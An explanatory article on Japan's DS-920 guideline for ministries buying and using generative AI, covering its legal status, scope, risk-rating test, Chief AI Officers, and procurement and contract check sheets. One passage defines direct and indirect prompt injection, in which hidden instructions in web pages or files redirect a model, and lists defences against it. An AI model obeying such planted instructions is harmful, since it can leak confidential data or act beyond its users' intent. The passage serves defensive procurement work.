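# Japan's government guideline on buying and using generative AI (DS-920)

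## What the Guideline is, where it came from and whom it binds

The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI (the Guideline) sets the rules that Japan's ministries follow when they buy, run and oversee generative AI, software that produces text, images, program code and similar material. It is number DS-920 in a series of government standards for IT projects. The first edition is dated 27 May 2025. Version 2.0 followed on 12 June 2026 and took effect on 1 September 2026.

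Under the Guideline, each ministry appoints a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), a senior official who promotes the use of generative AI and is accountable for its risks. Ministries sort planned uses by risk and report those likely to be high-risk to the Advisory Board on the Utilization of Advanced AI, an expert panel run by the Digital Agency. Officials who buy a system use check sheets for the specification and the contract.

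The Guideline is meant to increase ministries' use of generative AI, and its risk controls were written with that aim. It describes itself as a guardrail for promoting use. It says ministries should quickly adopt low-risk applications, such as those for internal administration. The government also supports projects that may be high-risk, provided they are expected to bring real improvement and the ministry has dealt with the risks. The Guideline contains hardly any outright prohibitions, and even its strictest rule, on confidential information in public cloud services, allows exceptions.

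### Adoption and legal force

The executive board of the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society, a government body that coordinates digital policy across ministries, approved both editions in writing. It approved the first at its 19th meeting. The Digital Agency drafted that edition with the economy and communications ministries, according to its *The Guideline for Japanese Governments’ Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2025). The board approved the revision at its 23rd meeting, according to the agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026).

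The cover of the Japanese text of the first edition, the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), carries the label "Normative". Within the series, that label means officials must follow the document's rules when building and managing government information systems. The revised text, the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), keeps the label. The Guideline is therefore binding inside the government, but it is not a statute enacted by the Diet, Japan's parliament.

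Neither edition sets a penalty for ministries or officials who ignore the rules, or specifies whether ordinary civil-service discipline would apply. The guideline instead provides for supervision by the Digital Agency, whose founding law gives it central oversight of government IT projects. Under that power, the agency checks which generative AI systems ministries plan to introduce and how they are handling the risks, and it passes the results to the Advisory Board.

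Officials may also relax, drop or add individual requirements according to the project's phase, its risk level and how the AI will be used. The drafters give the example of a proof of concept, where applying every measure could be excessive. An internal tool for searching large numbers of documents may not need the usual controls on harmful or false output. This flexibility seems sensible, but it makes a breach hard to identify, because a ministry that has left out a requirement can often say it was balancing risk against effort.

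The Guideline does not directly bind companies that supply systems to the government. The officials who plan and run a system have to make sure the vendor complies, through the tender, the contract and their supervision. If a requirement is not in the specification or the contract, the Guideline gives the ministry no basis for enforcing it against the vendor.

### Earlier guidance

From 2023, ministries worked under an agreement on the use of ChatGPT and similar tools. The Guideline replaced version 2.1 of that agreement. The Digital Agency describes the Guideline as a further development of the agreement, whose purposes included keeping proper track of generative AI in government. A footnote to the rule on public cloud services in version 2.0 of the Guideline records that the agreement was abolished.

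That rule applies to services that anyone can use after accepting standard terms, such as consumer chatbots. In principle, officials may not enter information requiring confidentiality, which is government information that the state's security rules forbid disclosing freely. A model set of staff rules annexed to the Guideline allows an exception if the ministry's information security officer gives permission. Work that involves no such information still needs approval. The ministry must define in advance the tasks for which staff may use the service. An authorising official then reviews the purpose and range of users in each application and decides whether to approve it. The ministry keeps track of subsequent use.

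A second, more specific forerunner is a warning that the secretariat of the executive board issued on 6 February 2025 about using DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, and other generative AI at work. The concern was that if a service keeps its servers abroad, local law applies to them, and the local government may censor or seize the data they hold. The Guideline requires officials to pay attention to this warning, even when a service is free and the ministry buys nothing. They must weigh the risk and seek advice from the government's cybersecurity office before they decide. Neither edition of the Guideline bans DeepSeek or any other product by name.

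The third is the AI Guidelines for Business, voluntary guidance for companies from the communications and economy ministries. The first edition of the Guideline draws on version 1.1 of that guidance, dated 28 March 2025, and Version 2.0 draws on version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026. The Guideline takes many of its definitions from this guidance, including "AI governance", which means designing and running technical, organisational and social arrangements that keep risks at a level acceptable to those affected while making the most of the benefits.

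The ten common principles come from the same source:

- human-centredness
- safety
- fairness
- privacy
- security
- transparency
- accountability
- education and literacy
- fair competition
- innovation

Government officials who buy or use generative AI must follow these principles, which are voluntary for companies.

### Relation to the AI Promotion Act

The first edition of the Guideline does not mention the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), Japan's law on promoting the research, development and use of AI. The Diet appears to have passed the Act on 28 May 2025, one day after the board adopted that edition, so the Act cannot have been the edition's legal basis.

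Version 2.0 cites the Act along with two instruments that the government made under it. One is the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025. The other is a set of guidelines on the proper research, development and use of AI, which the government's AI Strategy Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025. The December guidelines bear most directly on the state's own conduct, because they set it four tasks:

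1. to promote innovation by using AI actively and taking the lead in doing so
2. to raise AI literacy across society
3. to examine how AI governance should work
4. to meet its duty of accountability as a public administration

The Digital Agency added these four tasks to the Guideline's statement of purpose. It kept the basis of the first edition's statement, the three ideals of Japan's 2019 principles for a human-centred AI society: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability.

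None of this amounts to a statutory mandate. Version 2.0 cites no article of the Act that required a guideline on government procurement, and it still bases its binding force on its place in the series of IT standards. It is best understood as an administrative rule that the government has brought into line with the Act and the policies made under it.

### Which bodies and systems fall within it

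The Guideline applies to central government information systems that have generative AI of a covered kind as a component, whether they run in the cloud or on a ministry's own machines. Several kinds of system fall entirely outside it:

- systems that handle specially designated secrets, the category protected by a 2013 law
- systems that handle important economic security information, protected by a 2024 law
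- systems that handle documents which the government's record-keeping rules class as secret
- systems that handle sensitive information on national security or on public safety and order, or information that could become such

The last exclusion is the broadest because "information that could become" sensitive is open-ended, while the other three exclusions refer to existing legal or administrative categories. Version 2.0 did not narrow it, and neither edition specifies who decides whether a system qualifies. None of the Guideline applies to an excluded system, including the risk assessment and the reports to the Advisory Board, although other rules on secrecy and security still do. The Guideline therefore probably does not cover some of the uses in which an error could do the most harm, such as in policing or defence.

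Independent administrative agencies (public bodies at arm's length from ministries), certain corporations designated under the cybersecurity law, and local governments have no duty to comply with the Guideline. The government "expects" the agencies and corporations to conform to it, and hopes that local governments will consult it where necessary.

### Which kinds of AI it covers

The first edition covered only text-generating AI that has a large language model as a component. If a system produced both text and images, the rules applied to the text. The edition left out images, video and AI agents, which were to be considered as government use and the rules in Japan and abroad developed.

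By early 2026 officials had decided to widen the guideline's scope. In the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026), slides for the Advisory Board's third meeting on 10 March, the board's secretariat cited the rapid development of the technology and its uses, and the possibility of unforeseen risks. Version 2.0 therefore covers, in principle, systems that take text and speech as input and produce text, images or speech.

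Version 2.0 sets no specific measures for systems that take in images or video, systems that generate video, or AI agents, with the partial exception of a set of rules for systems that let staff build their own agents. It otherwise covers them only through its oversight arrangements, such as the CAIO and the Advisory Board, and its rules for "risk cases". A risk case is a failure specific to generative AI, or a sign of one, that could have serious effects, such as a discriminatory or false output that harms someone.

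The definition of an agent also comes from the AI Guidelines for Business, and it is broad. It covers any AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously towards a particular goal, and a modest degree of autonomy is enough. Much newer software could meet this definition. A ministry must report and respond to failures in such software, but it has no detailed requirements to include when buying it.

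The new boundary may also have loosened the rules for some systems. The first edition set no limit on the kind of input, so, read literally, its full requirements applied to a language model that reads scanned forms and summarizes them. Under Version 2.0, that system seems to be subject only to the oversight and incident rules, because it takes images as input. The drafters may not have intended this.

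### Timeline

The government consulted the public on both editions. The first consultation, announced in the Digital Agency's *Opinions will be invited on the (proposed) Guidelines for the Procurement*, lasted about two weeks. The second, announced by the Digital Agency (2026), lasted about three.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Ministries agree on rules for ChatGPT and similar tools |
| 6 February 2025 | Warning on DeepSeek and other generative AI |
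| 28 March to 11 April 2025 | First public consultation |
| 27 May 2025 | Board adopts the first edition |
| Fiscal 2025 | Ministries start on the governance arrangements and follow the other rules as far as possible |
| 19 and 23 December 2025 | Government adopts the AI guidelines and the AI Basic Plan |
| 18 March to 8 April 2026 | Second public consultation |
| Fiscal 2026 | First edition applies in full, including to planning and tenders before April 2026 for that year's projects |
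| 12 June 2026 | Board adopts Version 2.0 |
| 30 June 2026 | Deadline for ministries to settle the measures that Version 2.0 requires of CAIOs |
| 1 July 2026 | Oversight and incident rules extend to agents, video and image input |
| 1 September 2026 | Version 2.0 takes effect as a whole |

The second consultation opened two weeks before the first edition applied in full. The draft revision was therefore written after less than ten months of partial application, and it is better evidence of how the technology had changed than of how well the original rules had worked. Oversight came first in the staggered schedule. Ministries had 18 days from adoption to settle the CAIO's measures, and agents came under supervision two months before the new purchasing and operating rules took effect.

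### Who does what

The Guideline divides responsibility among five roles, all held by government officials. Two of them are called developer and provider, although these names usually refer to companies.

| Role | Task | Nearest role in the AI Guidelines for Business |
|---|---|---|
| CAIO | Sets the ministry's policy on generative AI and oversees use and risk | Executive in charge of the business |
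| Planner | Proposes a use, defines what the system must do, and leads its purchase or development | AI developer or AI provider |
| Developer | Builds the system, where officials do this themselves | AI developer (in Version 2.0, also AI provider) |
| Provider | Runs the finished system for officials or the public | AI provider |
| User | Works with the system as a government employee | AI user |

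Ministries often have no one in the developer's role, because they mostly commission systems from outside. In that case the planner writes the developer's obligations into the specification and the contract. Officials who build a system themselves follow the part of the AI Guidelines for Business for developers.

The Guideline does not address users directly, but they must follow two sets of rules that other officials base on it: the CAIO's rules for the whole ministry and the planner's rules for the particular system. A member of the public who asks a ministry's chatbot a question is not a "user" in this sense. The Japanese text has a separate word for users in general, including both officials and citizens, a distinction easily lost in English.

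These roles can also be split across several ministries for a single system. When the Digital Agency supplies a shared service, its staff may be the planners and providers while the users work elsewhere. The bodies involved must then decide what each is responsible for and manage the risks together.

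## Appointing a Chief AI Officer and deciding whether a use is high-risk

A ministry's first task under the Guideline is to appoint its Chief AI Officer (CAIO). The CAIO and the planner of each project then judge whether the planned use is likely to be high-risk.

### The CAIO's rank and duties

A ministry's chief digital officer is in charge of its digital reforms, and the CAIO takes on the AI part of that work. The Digital Agency expects the CAIO to be the chief digital officer or someone of deputy rank, so a ministry can appoint one without creating a new position. The appointee already has authority over IT projects but may have little time for the extra work.

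The CAIO's duties are to:

- promote the use of generative AI in the ministry's work
- keep track of all the ministry's generative AI systems, from planning and purchase to operation and risk cases
- issue rules for staff and a procedure for risk cases, and keep both up to date
- arrange training
- decide which projects to report to the Advisory Board
- send the Board an overview of the ministry's systems and their use about every three months
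- take part in audits of generative AI systems (since Version 2.0)

The CAIO bases the staff rules on a template in Annex 2. Under the template, staff take responsibility for any output they use at work. They check its accuracy and fairness, and leave it out if they are unsure whether it is fit for use. They may enter personal information only if the system's own rules allow it, and then only as much as the purpose requires. They must first make sure that the vendor will not use the data for machine learning, because that could break the privacy law. Version 2.0 added advice on intellectual property. For example, staff should avoid prompts that refer to a particular trademark or person, and should try to keep their prompts as a record of how they produced the material.

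Each ministry's project management office already audits its IT systems under the government's general standards. Version 2.0 brings the CAIO into the audits of generative AI systems. These audits should cover, among other things, whether the ministry has carried out its risk measures for high-risk systems. The guideline also encourages CAIOs to share useful findings with the Advisory Board.

At the Board's March 2026 meeting, a member named Naganuma warned that the CAIO's workload could become enormous, according to the minutes (Digital Agency, *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード*, 2026). The Board's secretariat replied that CAIOs and their support staff kept up by attending Board meetings and a separate liaison meeting. Kawasaki, a parliamentary vice-minister, suggested building some rules into the software, such as a filter that stops staff from entering confidential information. These ideas might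 save CAIOs some time, but the minutes record no promise of more staff.

### The Advisory Board and the Digital Agency's support

The Advisory Board consists of experts on AI policy, the use of AI, risk management and cybersecurity, and may include officials. Nine members attended its January 2026 meeting. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which publishes guidance on evaluating AI systems, takes part in the Board's work through its membership and secretariat.

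The Board follows how ministries buy and use generative AI, and collects examples of good practice and reports of risk cases. It assesses projects that are likely to be high-risk and advises on reducing the risks. It also reviews the Guideline. The Board publishes summaries of its discussions but withholds some papers so that members can speak frankly, which limits what outsiders can learn about a particular project.

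The Digital Agency supports ministries and supervises them in three other ways:

- **Consultation desk.** Ministries can ask about the Guideline, technical matters, purchasing and borderline risk ratings. In March 2026 the secretariat told the Board that the desk could also share examples from other ministries, including which services they used, although its collection was still growing.
- **Liaison meeting.** The agency brings the CAIOs together to hear about the Board's discussions and the state of AI use and governance across government. Version 2.0 added warnings about generative AI systems to the agenda. These can reach ministries much faster than a revision of the Guideline.
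- **Project checks.** Planners tell the agency about planned systems, their risk analysis and countermeasures, and how they will handle government data. This applies to all generative AI systems that the Guideline fully covers, including those the ministry considers low-risk.

### The questions in each edition

The high-risk assessment sheet (Annex 1) is a short form that the ministry fills in based on its plans for the project. The form classifies the use as either likely or unlikely to be high-risk. Version 2.0 has three questions, down from four in the first edition.

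| Subject | First edition | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Could negligence in this work have grave effects? | Could a defect in the AI's output have grave effects? (now the first question) |
| Users | People outside government; officials in several ministries; officials in one ministry | The general public; specific outside users able to judge outputs; officials in several ministries; officials in one ministry |
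| Data | Does the system store or learn from personal or confidential information, handle it without doing so, or not handle it? | No question |
| Judgement of output | Does an official judge whether the output is appropriate before using it? | Does an official or similar person judge this? |

In both editions, the examples of work where grave effects are possible include work that affects people's basic rights, safety, lives or property; work in sensitive policy areas; and work that requires a professional qualification or a high degree of explanation. Version 2.0 added work that could seriously affect a company's business.

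In the first edition, whether a use was high-risk depended on combinations of answers. The Digital Agency gave two examples of likely high-risk use. One was a service for people outside government in which a malfunction could seriously affect their rights or safety. The other was using personal information in work that affected life, health or property, with a risk of infringing someone's rights. The second counted as high-risk even if the system neither stored the information nor learned from it.

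Slides that the Digital Agency prepared for the Board's January 2026 meeting describe other results of the original test:

- A use involving personal information or information of confidentiality class 2 (sensitive material below the level of secret documents) could come out as high-risk even if the ministry controlled access properly.
- Local government staff and companies counted as members of the public, which made their use high-risk.
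- If the task had no grave effects, the result could differ between a system for one ministry and a system for several.
- A system for such a task within one ministry could come out as low-risk even if nobody judged its output.

The original form also let planners answer "undecided at the planning stage", and the flow chart grouped this with the riskiest answer to each question. Version 2.0 removed the option, so planners now answer according to what they expect at that stage. A project with open questions can therefore get a low rating if its planners make optimistic assumptions.

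The Version 2.0 test is easier to follow:

1. **Task.** If a defect in the output could have grave effects, the use is likely to be high-risk and the test ends. Otherwise the planner goes on to the users.
2. **Users.** Use by the general public appears to lead straight to a high-risk result. This fits the secretariat's reasoning, which puts outside users able to judge outputs on the same footing as officials but leaves the general public in a riskier group. For officials and those outside users, the planner goes on to the last question.
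3. **Judgement of output.** If nobody judges whether the output is appropriate before it takes effect, the use is likely to be high-risk. If someone does, it is unlikely to be.

A use therefore gets a low rating only if it passes all three steps. This result is a suggestion. In the first edition, the CAIO made the final judgement based on the sheet. Under Version 2.0, CAIOs should treat the sheet as one reference and also consider how the particular system will work, such as whether users can easily check the sources of an answer.

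### Why the test changed

The largest change was removing the data question. According to the Digital Agency's slides for the March 2026 meeting, the secretariat expected more ministries to use generative AI with personal and confidential information. It argued that proper safeguards would limit the risk of leaks, so such information should not by itself make a use high-risk. Government security standards already require access controls that match the sensitivity of the information.

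Okada, a Board member, broadly supported the new test but objected to dropping the question entirely. The minutes of the January meeting, the Digital Agency's *第2回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026), record the concern that seeing only the deletion might make citizens anxious. The secretariat agreed to explain elsewhere in the Guideline how the government protects such data. Version 2.0 therefore requires access controls and logs of inputs and outputs. It also tells planners to deal with the danger, specific to generative AI, that a system may learn from one person's input and reveal it to another.

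These safeguards may well protect data better than a question on a form did, but the old question could also bring a project to the Board's attention. A project to buy a tool that summarises personal files for a ministry's own staff can now get a low rating if the ministry considers the task free of grave effects and staff check the summaries. The Board would then hear of it only through the ministry's regular reports or the Digital Agency's checks. The CAIO must still consult the ministry's chief information security officer if security affects the rating.

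Several smaller changes made the test more lenient or clearer. The secretariat saw no reason to rate a system for several ministries differently from one for a single ministry, because staff in all of them receive training and follow rules on generative AI. It applied similar reasoning to outside users who know enough about the work or about the risks of generative AI to judge outputs. It also replaced the word "negligence" because it was unclear whose negligence the question referred to.

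The test became stricter in one respect. The first edition allowed a low risk rating for unchecked output within a single ministry, but the Guideline was about to cover images and AI agents as well. The secretariat said it could not yet generalise about the effects of unchecked output from such systems, so it decided to treat all of it as likely to be high-risk.

### The examples in Version 2.0

Version 2.0 includes three worked examples, and the first edition would probably have treated at least two of them differently.

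| Example | First edition | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| An error in the AI's output affects an official procedure and could halt a company's business | Uncertain, because the list of grave effects did not mention companies | Possibly high-risk at the first question |
| A search tool summarises services that match a registered person's needs and guides the person to the right official page | High-risk, because the user is outside government | Low-risk |
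| A system writes and sends replies to emails without an official checking them | Low-risk if one ministry used it for work without grave effects and the data question did not raise the rating | High-risk at the last question |

The last question matters even for routine work such as email. In March 2026 the secretariat told the Board that major services already allowed users to connect AI to other software and send replies automatically. Once a user has set this up, a message can go out before anyone has read it. Version 2.0 therefore has special rules for systems that let staff build agents. The ministry must either restrict agents that act on unchecked output or require staff to report them before use. If the report goes to the official who runs the system, that official must pass it to the CAIO.

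The search example is harder to reconcile with the test. Version 2.0 counts the registered users among outsiders who can judge outputs using their own knowledge of generative AI or of the work, but registering on a website does not give anyone that knowledge. The low rating makes more sense if the tool only points people to official pages where they can check the details, but a ministry could easily take the example to mean that a login is enough for a low rating.

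### Rating a benefits chatbot

Suppose a ministry plans a chatbot that tells any visitor to its website whether they seem to qualify for a benefit. No official checks the answers before people see them. A wrong answer could lead someone entitled to the benefit not to apply.

Under the first edition, this would probably be high-risk. The users are outside government and an error could seriously affect their rights, so the case closely resembles that edition's first example.

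Under Version 2.0, the test would end at the first question with a high-risk result, because the same error could cost people money. The ministry might object that the chatbot gives only general information and that officials will decide on the applications. Even if the CAIO accepted this, the chatbot would still appear high-risk at the second question, because the general public would use it.

The ministry could make the chatbot more like the search tool in the low-risk example by requiring people to register and linking to the official rules with every answer. The CAIO would then have to decide whether a person looking for a benefit can judge the answers. The definition of capable outside users suggests not, but the low-risk example gives some support for a low rating.

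### What a high-risk rating leads to

A ministry can continue a project rated high-risk without a licence. The CAIO reports the project's content and purpose to the Board, along with the measures to reduce risk and maintain quality. The Board assesses the project and gives advice, but Version 2.0 does not oblige the ministry to wait for that advice or follow it. The ministry may also need to add requirements to the specification and the contract.

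In a one-page summary of the 2025 draft, the Digital Agency presents the Board and the consultation desk as the way to support higher-risk projects.

One example of such advice is the Board's discussion of a chatbot for the general public, which the National Tax Agency expects to introduce in 2028. A working group of the Board discussed the chatbot's risks, and the full Board took up the results in January 2026. Yoshinaga, a member, stressed the need to guide users to human staff until the technology could answer reliably enough. Torisawa, another member, pointed out that tax law has many special provisions, so a true answer could still mislead by leaving out a relevant rule. Torisawa also wanted the staff who take over a conversation to know which points users tend to miss. The secretariat said it would pass the comments on to the tax agency. The minutes do not record how the agency had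 rated the project.

The advice was specific and came years before the planned launch, when changes are still easy to make. However, the tax agency doesn't have to follow it.

### Ministries rate their own projects

The system's main weakness, visible in the Guideline's own text, is that the ministry that wants a project also rates its risk. The CAIO, who makes the final decision, must also promote generative AI. A high rating means more work for both the CAIO and the planner. The most important question, whether a defect could have grave effects, leaves much room for judgement.

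Criticism within the Board has focused on consistency. In January 2026, Naganuma reported on interviews with companies connected to Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Most of the companies found the original four questions easy to understand, but some wanted concrete examples of work with grave effects. In March, Naganuma warned that ratings could vary between ministries and between projects if the Board left too much of this judgement to individual CAIOs.

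The secretariat replied that there were still few high-risk projects and that it would consider more detailed criteria as cases accumulated. It said the consultation desk was meanwhile keeping ministries' judgements from differing too much. The desk can do this only for projects that ministries bring to it. The small number of high-risk projects is also weak evidence that the test works, because ministries may be choosing safe uses or rating risky ones too low.

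The Guideline contains several checks on wrong risk ratings. For example, the Board can request a report on any project, even one the ministry considers low-risk, and the ministry must provide it. But the Board has to notice the project first. In March, Torisawa complained that the summary of ministries' regular reports wasn't detailed enough to show what the Board should do next, and asked for at least an outline of each system and its purpose. The secretariat said it would consider collecting more information. The CAIO makes the final decision on the rating, even after a special report.

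Ministries must also report a project if a change of circumstances makes it potentially high-risk during development, at release or in operation, or if they later discover that a potentially high-risk system contains generative AI. This should catch many honest mistakes, but the ministry that made the original judgement has to notice the change. The new audits are similarly limited, because the ministry's own project management office carries them out and sharing the findings with the Board is optional.

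The Digital Agency's project checks are probably the strongest safeguard, because they come from outside the ministry and apply even when a use is not rated high-risk. They are less independent when the agency supplies the system itself, as it does with Gennai, the generative AI platform it is currently extending to other ministries.

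## Writing the specification and the contract

After the risk rating, the planner writes the terms that will bind the vendor. How much the planner can demand depends first on how the ministry buys the system.

### Three purchase routes

Both editions of the Guideline describe three typical routes:

| Route | Custom development | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | The vendor's standard terms only |
| B | No | Standard terms plus a separate contract |
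| C | Yes | A separate contract |

Route A is normally only for work without confidential information. The ministry cannot add conditions under this route, so the planner compares the vendor's standard terms with the two check sheets. The planner asks whether the ministry can do without the requirements in the sheets and whether any of the vendor's terms contradict them. If the ministry needs something the standard terms do not offer, the planner considers route B or C.

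For example, a ministry could use route A for a chatbot that helps staff polish a speech already made public. If staff also want to summarise unpublished policy drafts, the ministry will normally need at least a separate contract.

Planners should also check whether a shared government service would meet their needs. A 2025 law obliges ministries to consider the Government Cloud, the state's common cloud environment, when they build information systems. The Guideline says they should consider it for generative AI too, because a tool that runs there may be cheaper, more secure and easier to connect to other systems.

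### When ISMAP applies

ISMAP is the government's security assessment scheme for cloud services. If a ministry buys a cloud service that will handle information requiring confidentiality, the planner must in principle choose one from the ISMAP lists.

An ISMAP-listed service still has to meet the Guideline's requirements, as the Digital Agency warned planners in the first edition. ISMAP deals with the security of cloud services, while the Guideline deals with risks specific to generative AI, such as false or discriminatory answers.

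Many cloud companies offer models made by other developers. Such a model does not need its own ISMAP registration if the cloud company runs the model on its own AI development platform, has registered that platform, and applies its security controls to the data the model handles. The data is then normally considered to meet ISMAP's security requirements. This guidance appeared in a notice on the ISMAP website on 9 January 2026, and the Digital Agency added it to Version 2.0 as a footnote.

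This should let ministries adopt new models without waiting for a separate assessment of each one. However, the platform's registration covers only data security, so the planner has to examine the model's quality and behaviour separately.

### The procurement check sheet

The procurement check sheet (Annex 3) lists requirements for planners to copy into the specification. Basic requirements apply in principle to every system. Conditional ones apply only in certain cases, such as when the public will use the system. Bonus items are optional and can earn a bidder extra points.

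| Group | First edition | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's organisation | 5 basic | 5 basic |
| Development and operation | 4 basic, 5 bonus | 5 basic, 5 bonus |
| System functions | 10 basic, 4 conditional, 1 bonus | 10 basic, 7 conditional, 1 bonus |
| Total | 29: 19 basic, 4 conditional, 6 bonus | 33: 20 basic, 7 conditional, 6 bonus |

In the first edition, the requirement to prevent the system from unfairly steering users' decisions has no label of its own, but it seems to share the public-use label of the item above it. The count depends on this reading. Version 2.0 gives the requirement that label explicitly.

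The requirements for the vendor's organisation are general. The vendor must be able to declare that it follows the common principles of the AI Guidelines for Business. It must also have AI governance in place, keep up with the technology, train its staff and have a procedure for security incidents and risk cases.

A reference sheet suggests measures for meeting each requirement and evidence that the planner can ask for. Vendors may meet the requirements in other ways. Version 2.0 makes it clearer that bidders should propose the measures and the planner should assess them. The sheet covers only matters specific to generative AI, so planners also need the government's ordinary template for IT specifications.

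### What some of the requirements involve

The vendor must be able to name the model and version it uses. DS-920 suggests publishing a list of available models and versions, and a bidder can provide a document explaining how it discloses them. Without this information, a ministry could hardly tell whether a change in the answers came from a new model.

**Model updates.** The vendor must reduce the risks of a major update or a move to another model. The first edition suggested testing the new model's quality and safety before the change. As evidence, a bidder could describe how its system makes such testing possible. A general claim of improvement can't replace this test, because a new model may be better on average but worse at the ministry's particular task.

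**False output.** The vendor must take steps to prevent false or misleading information. One suggested test compares different models' answers to the same factual questions, and the bidder submits the results. Agreement is limited evidence that an answer is correct, because two models can make the same mistake. Other tests are for systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software looks up documents and the model bases its answer on them. These tests measure how relevant the answer is to those documents and whether it is consistent with them.

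**Prompt injection** is an attack in which someone writes input that makes the model ignore its instructions, for example to reveal confidential data. The guideline's first edition suggested checking that such input could not get around the system's defences or trigger unintended actions in connected software. It also suggested screening prompts against a list of banned content. A bidder could submit a description of its checks.

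In both editions, output suited to Japan's language and culture earns only bonus points, but grammatical, readable output falls under a basic requirement. The first edition named two Japanese-language benchmarks, JGLUE and JMMLU, whose results a bidder could submit. For general quality, it named JMMLU (knowledge), JHumanEval (programming) and JBBQ (social bias).

Version 2.0 no longer names these benchmarks. In slides for the Advisory Board's March 2026 meeting, the Digital Agency proposed listing specific tools and benchmarks only in a version for government use, citing risks from disclosure. Keeping the benchmarks secret may stop vendors from tuning their models to the tests, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how thoroughly ministries test what they buy.

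Some of the suggested evidence is test results, but most is documents describing a method. A well-written bid could therefore satisfy much of the sheet without showing that the safeguards work. The planner must test the system against the specification before release, but by then the ministry has chosen the vendor.

### What Version 2.0 changed in the sheet

Version 2.0 has four more requirements than the first edition. One is a basic requirement on changing vendors. The other three are conditional and concern intellectual property and recovery after a failure.

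The first edition covered personal data, privacy and intellectual property in a single item. Version 2.0 splits it into three:

- The item on personal data and privacy suggests that, when outsiders may enter personal data, the system should in principle use their input only to answer them.
- For systems that handle intellectual property, the vendor must protect it when the system generates material. This includes people's rights over their image and the commercial use of their identity. One suggested measure is filtering.
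- If the project involves training a model, the vendor must protect intellectual property at that stage too. It should check its contracts with data suppliers and respect technical barriers to collecting data, such as passwords and robots.txt files, which tell automated programs which parts of a website to avoid.

The training item also covers Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, which allows some uses of works without permission. The vendor should confirm that the use is not for enjoying the work's content and does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. If the exception does not apply, the vendor needs permission.

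The new recovery requirement applies to systems that need high reliability. After detecting a failure, the vendor must be able to limit the damage and restore the service quickly. Suggested measures include switching immediately to another version or model, removing malicious training data, and providing a separate control interface that still works when the main system fails. The sheet does not define "high reliability", so planners have to decide which systems need this protection.

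Version 2.0 also expands the security measures, drawing on guidance from the communications ministry. It distinguishes direct prompt injection from indirect injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read, and covers denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system with requests that take a lot of computing power. The measures include training the model to resist malicious instructions, checking inputs and outputs, and limiting the permissions of the software that connects the model to other systems. Because no single measure is likely to remove the threat, officials should combine several where possible.

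A model may avoid certain subjects because of the law in its developer's country. Version 2.0 adds a suggestion that the vendor describe such restrictions and that the ministry choose a model whose biases and limits do not interfere with the intended use. Planners can use this guidance to examine foreign models, including the DeepSeek models that prompted a government warning.

The wording of several requirements also changed. The first edition required output to be free of harmful bias and unfair discrimination, while Version 2.0 requires the vendor to restrict output that contains them. The secretariat said it was revising wording that left unclear when a vendor had met a requirement. The new wording is more realistic, since no vendor can guarantee that a language model will never give a biased answer. But a vendor with a weak filter might also meet the new requirement unless the planner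 sets a measurable standard.

Version 2.0 made many of the suggested measures firmer. The first edition often called for a vendor with the technology to provide a safeguard, while Version 2.0 calls for a system that has the safeguard.

### Counting the requirements for two systems

Take the public benefits chatbot from the previous section, which is likely to be high-risk, and suppose that it also handles personal data. Under the first edition, 23 requirements apply:

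- the 19 basic requirements
- three for public use: users can tell that the output comes from AI, the system does not unfairly steer their decisions, and its output contains no harmful bias or unfair discrimination
- one for personal data, privacy and intellectual property

Under Version 2.0, at least 24 requirements apply: 20 basic ones, three for public use and one for personal data. The total rises to 25 if the ministry decides the chatbot needs high reliability. It could reach 27 if the project also involves intellectual property and training a model.

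A tool that helps officials search a large number of internal documents starts with the same 19 basic requirements in the first edition. The planner may drop the controls on harmful and false output, as in the Guideline's example, which leaves 17. If the documents contain personal data, the count rises to 18.

| System | First edition | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits chatbot with personal data | 23 | 24 to 27 |
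| Internal document search, no conditional items | 17 | 18 |
| Internal document search with personal data | 18 | 19 |

These figures apply if the planner drops only those two controls. The Guideline does not set 17 or 18 as a minimum, and a small trial might need fewer.

Dropping the control on false output is sensible if the tool only returns a list of documents, but much riskier if it also writes summaries, because officials may rely on a summary without opening the source. Several of the suggested tests for false output were designed for RAG systems, which include many document search tools. A planner who follows the Guideline's example too literally could therefore remove the tests the tool needs most.

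Security requirements also matter for internal tools. DS-920 suggests checking that access rights cover the documents a RAG system searches. Without this check, an official might obtain a confidential personnel file just by asking a question.

### Why the planner's skill matters

Planners can drop or add requirements, which helps avoid unnecessary ones but makes the quality of protection depend heavily on the planner. A planner with little technical knowledge may copy the whole sheet and drive up the cost, or leave out something essential.

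The Guideline recommends that people who know the work and people who know generative AI plan the system together. The Digital Agency's consultation desk can help, and each ministry must check purchase contracts against the Guideline as part of its oversight. Neither edition's main text tells planners to record why they left out a requirement, so an official checking the contract may find it hard to tell whether the omission was deliberate or a mistake.

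### The contract check sheet

The contract check sheet (Annex 4) lists matters to settle with the vendor. The first edition has eight:

1. inputs, such as prompts and raw training data
2. material the vendor makes from inputs, such as processed training data
3. outputs
4. material that users make from outputs
5. completion of the system
6. know-how
7. help after a security incident or risk case
8. action if the system no longer meets the expected quality

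For the first four items and know-how, the contract should define what it covers and settle ownership and permitted use. In the sheet, all eight items are mandatory in principle, but in the main text planners are only told to consider including them in the contract or specification. A planner could reasonably read the main text as permission to leave some out.

The contract should forbid the vendor to use or keep the ministry's inputs except to provide the system. This is probably the most important protection. The Digital Agency warned that without such a term, a vendor might be free to use the inputs as it liked. If the ministry allows other uses, the contract should specify the conditions, including how the vendor stores the data and whether models may be trained on it.

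The same ban covers material made from the inputs. Otherwise, a vendor could delete an official's prompts but keep a training dataset based on them. A note in the first edition allowed ministries to rely on an opt-out if the contract made clear that they were using it. Version 2.0 keeps the ban but omits this note.

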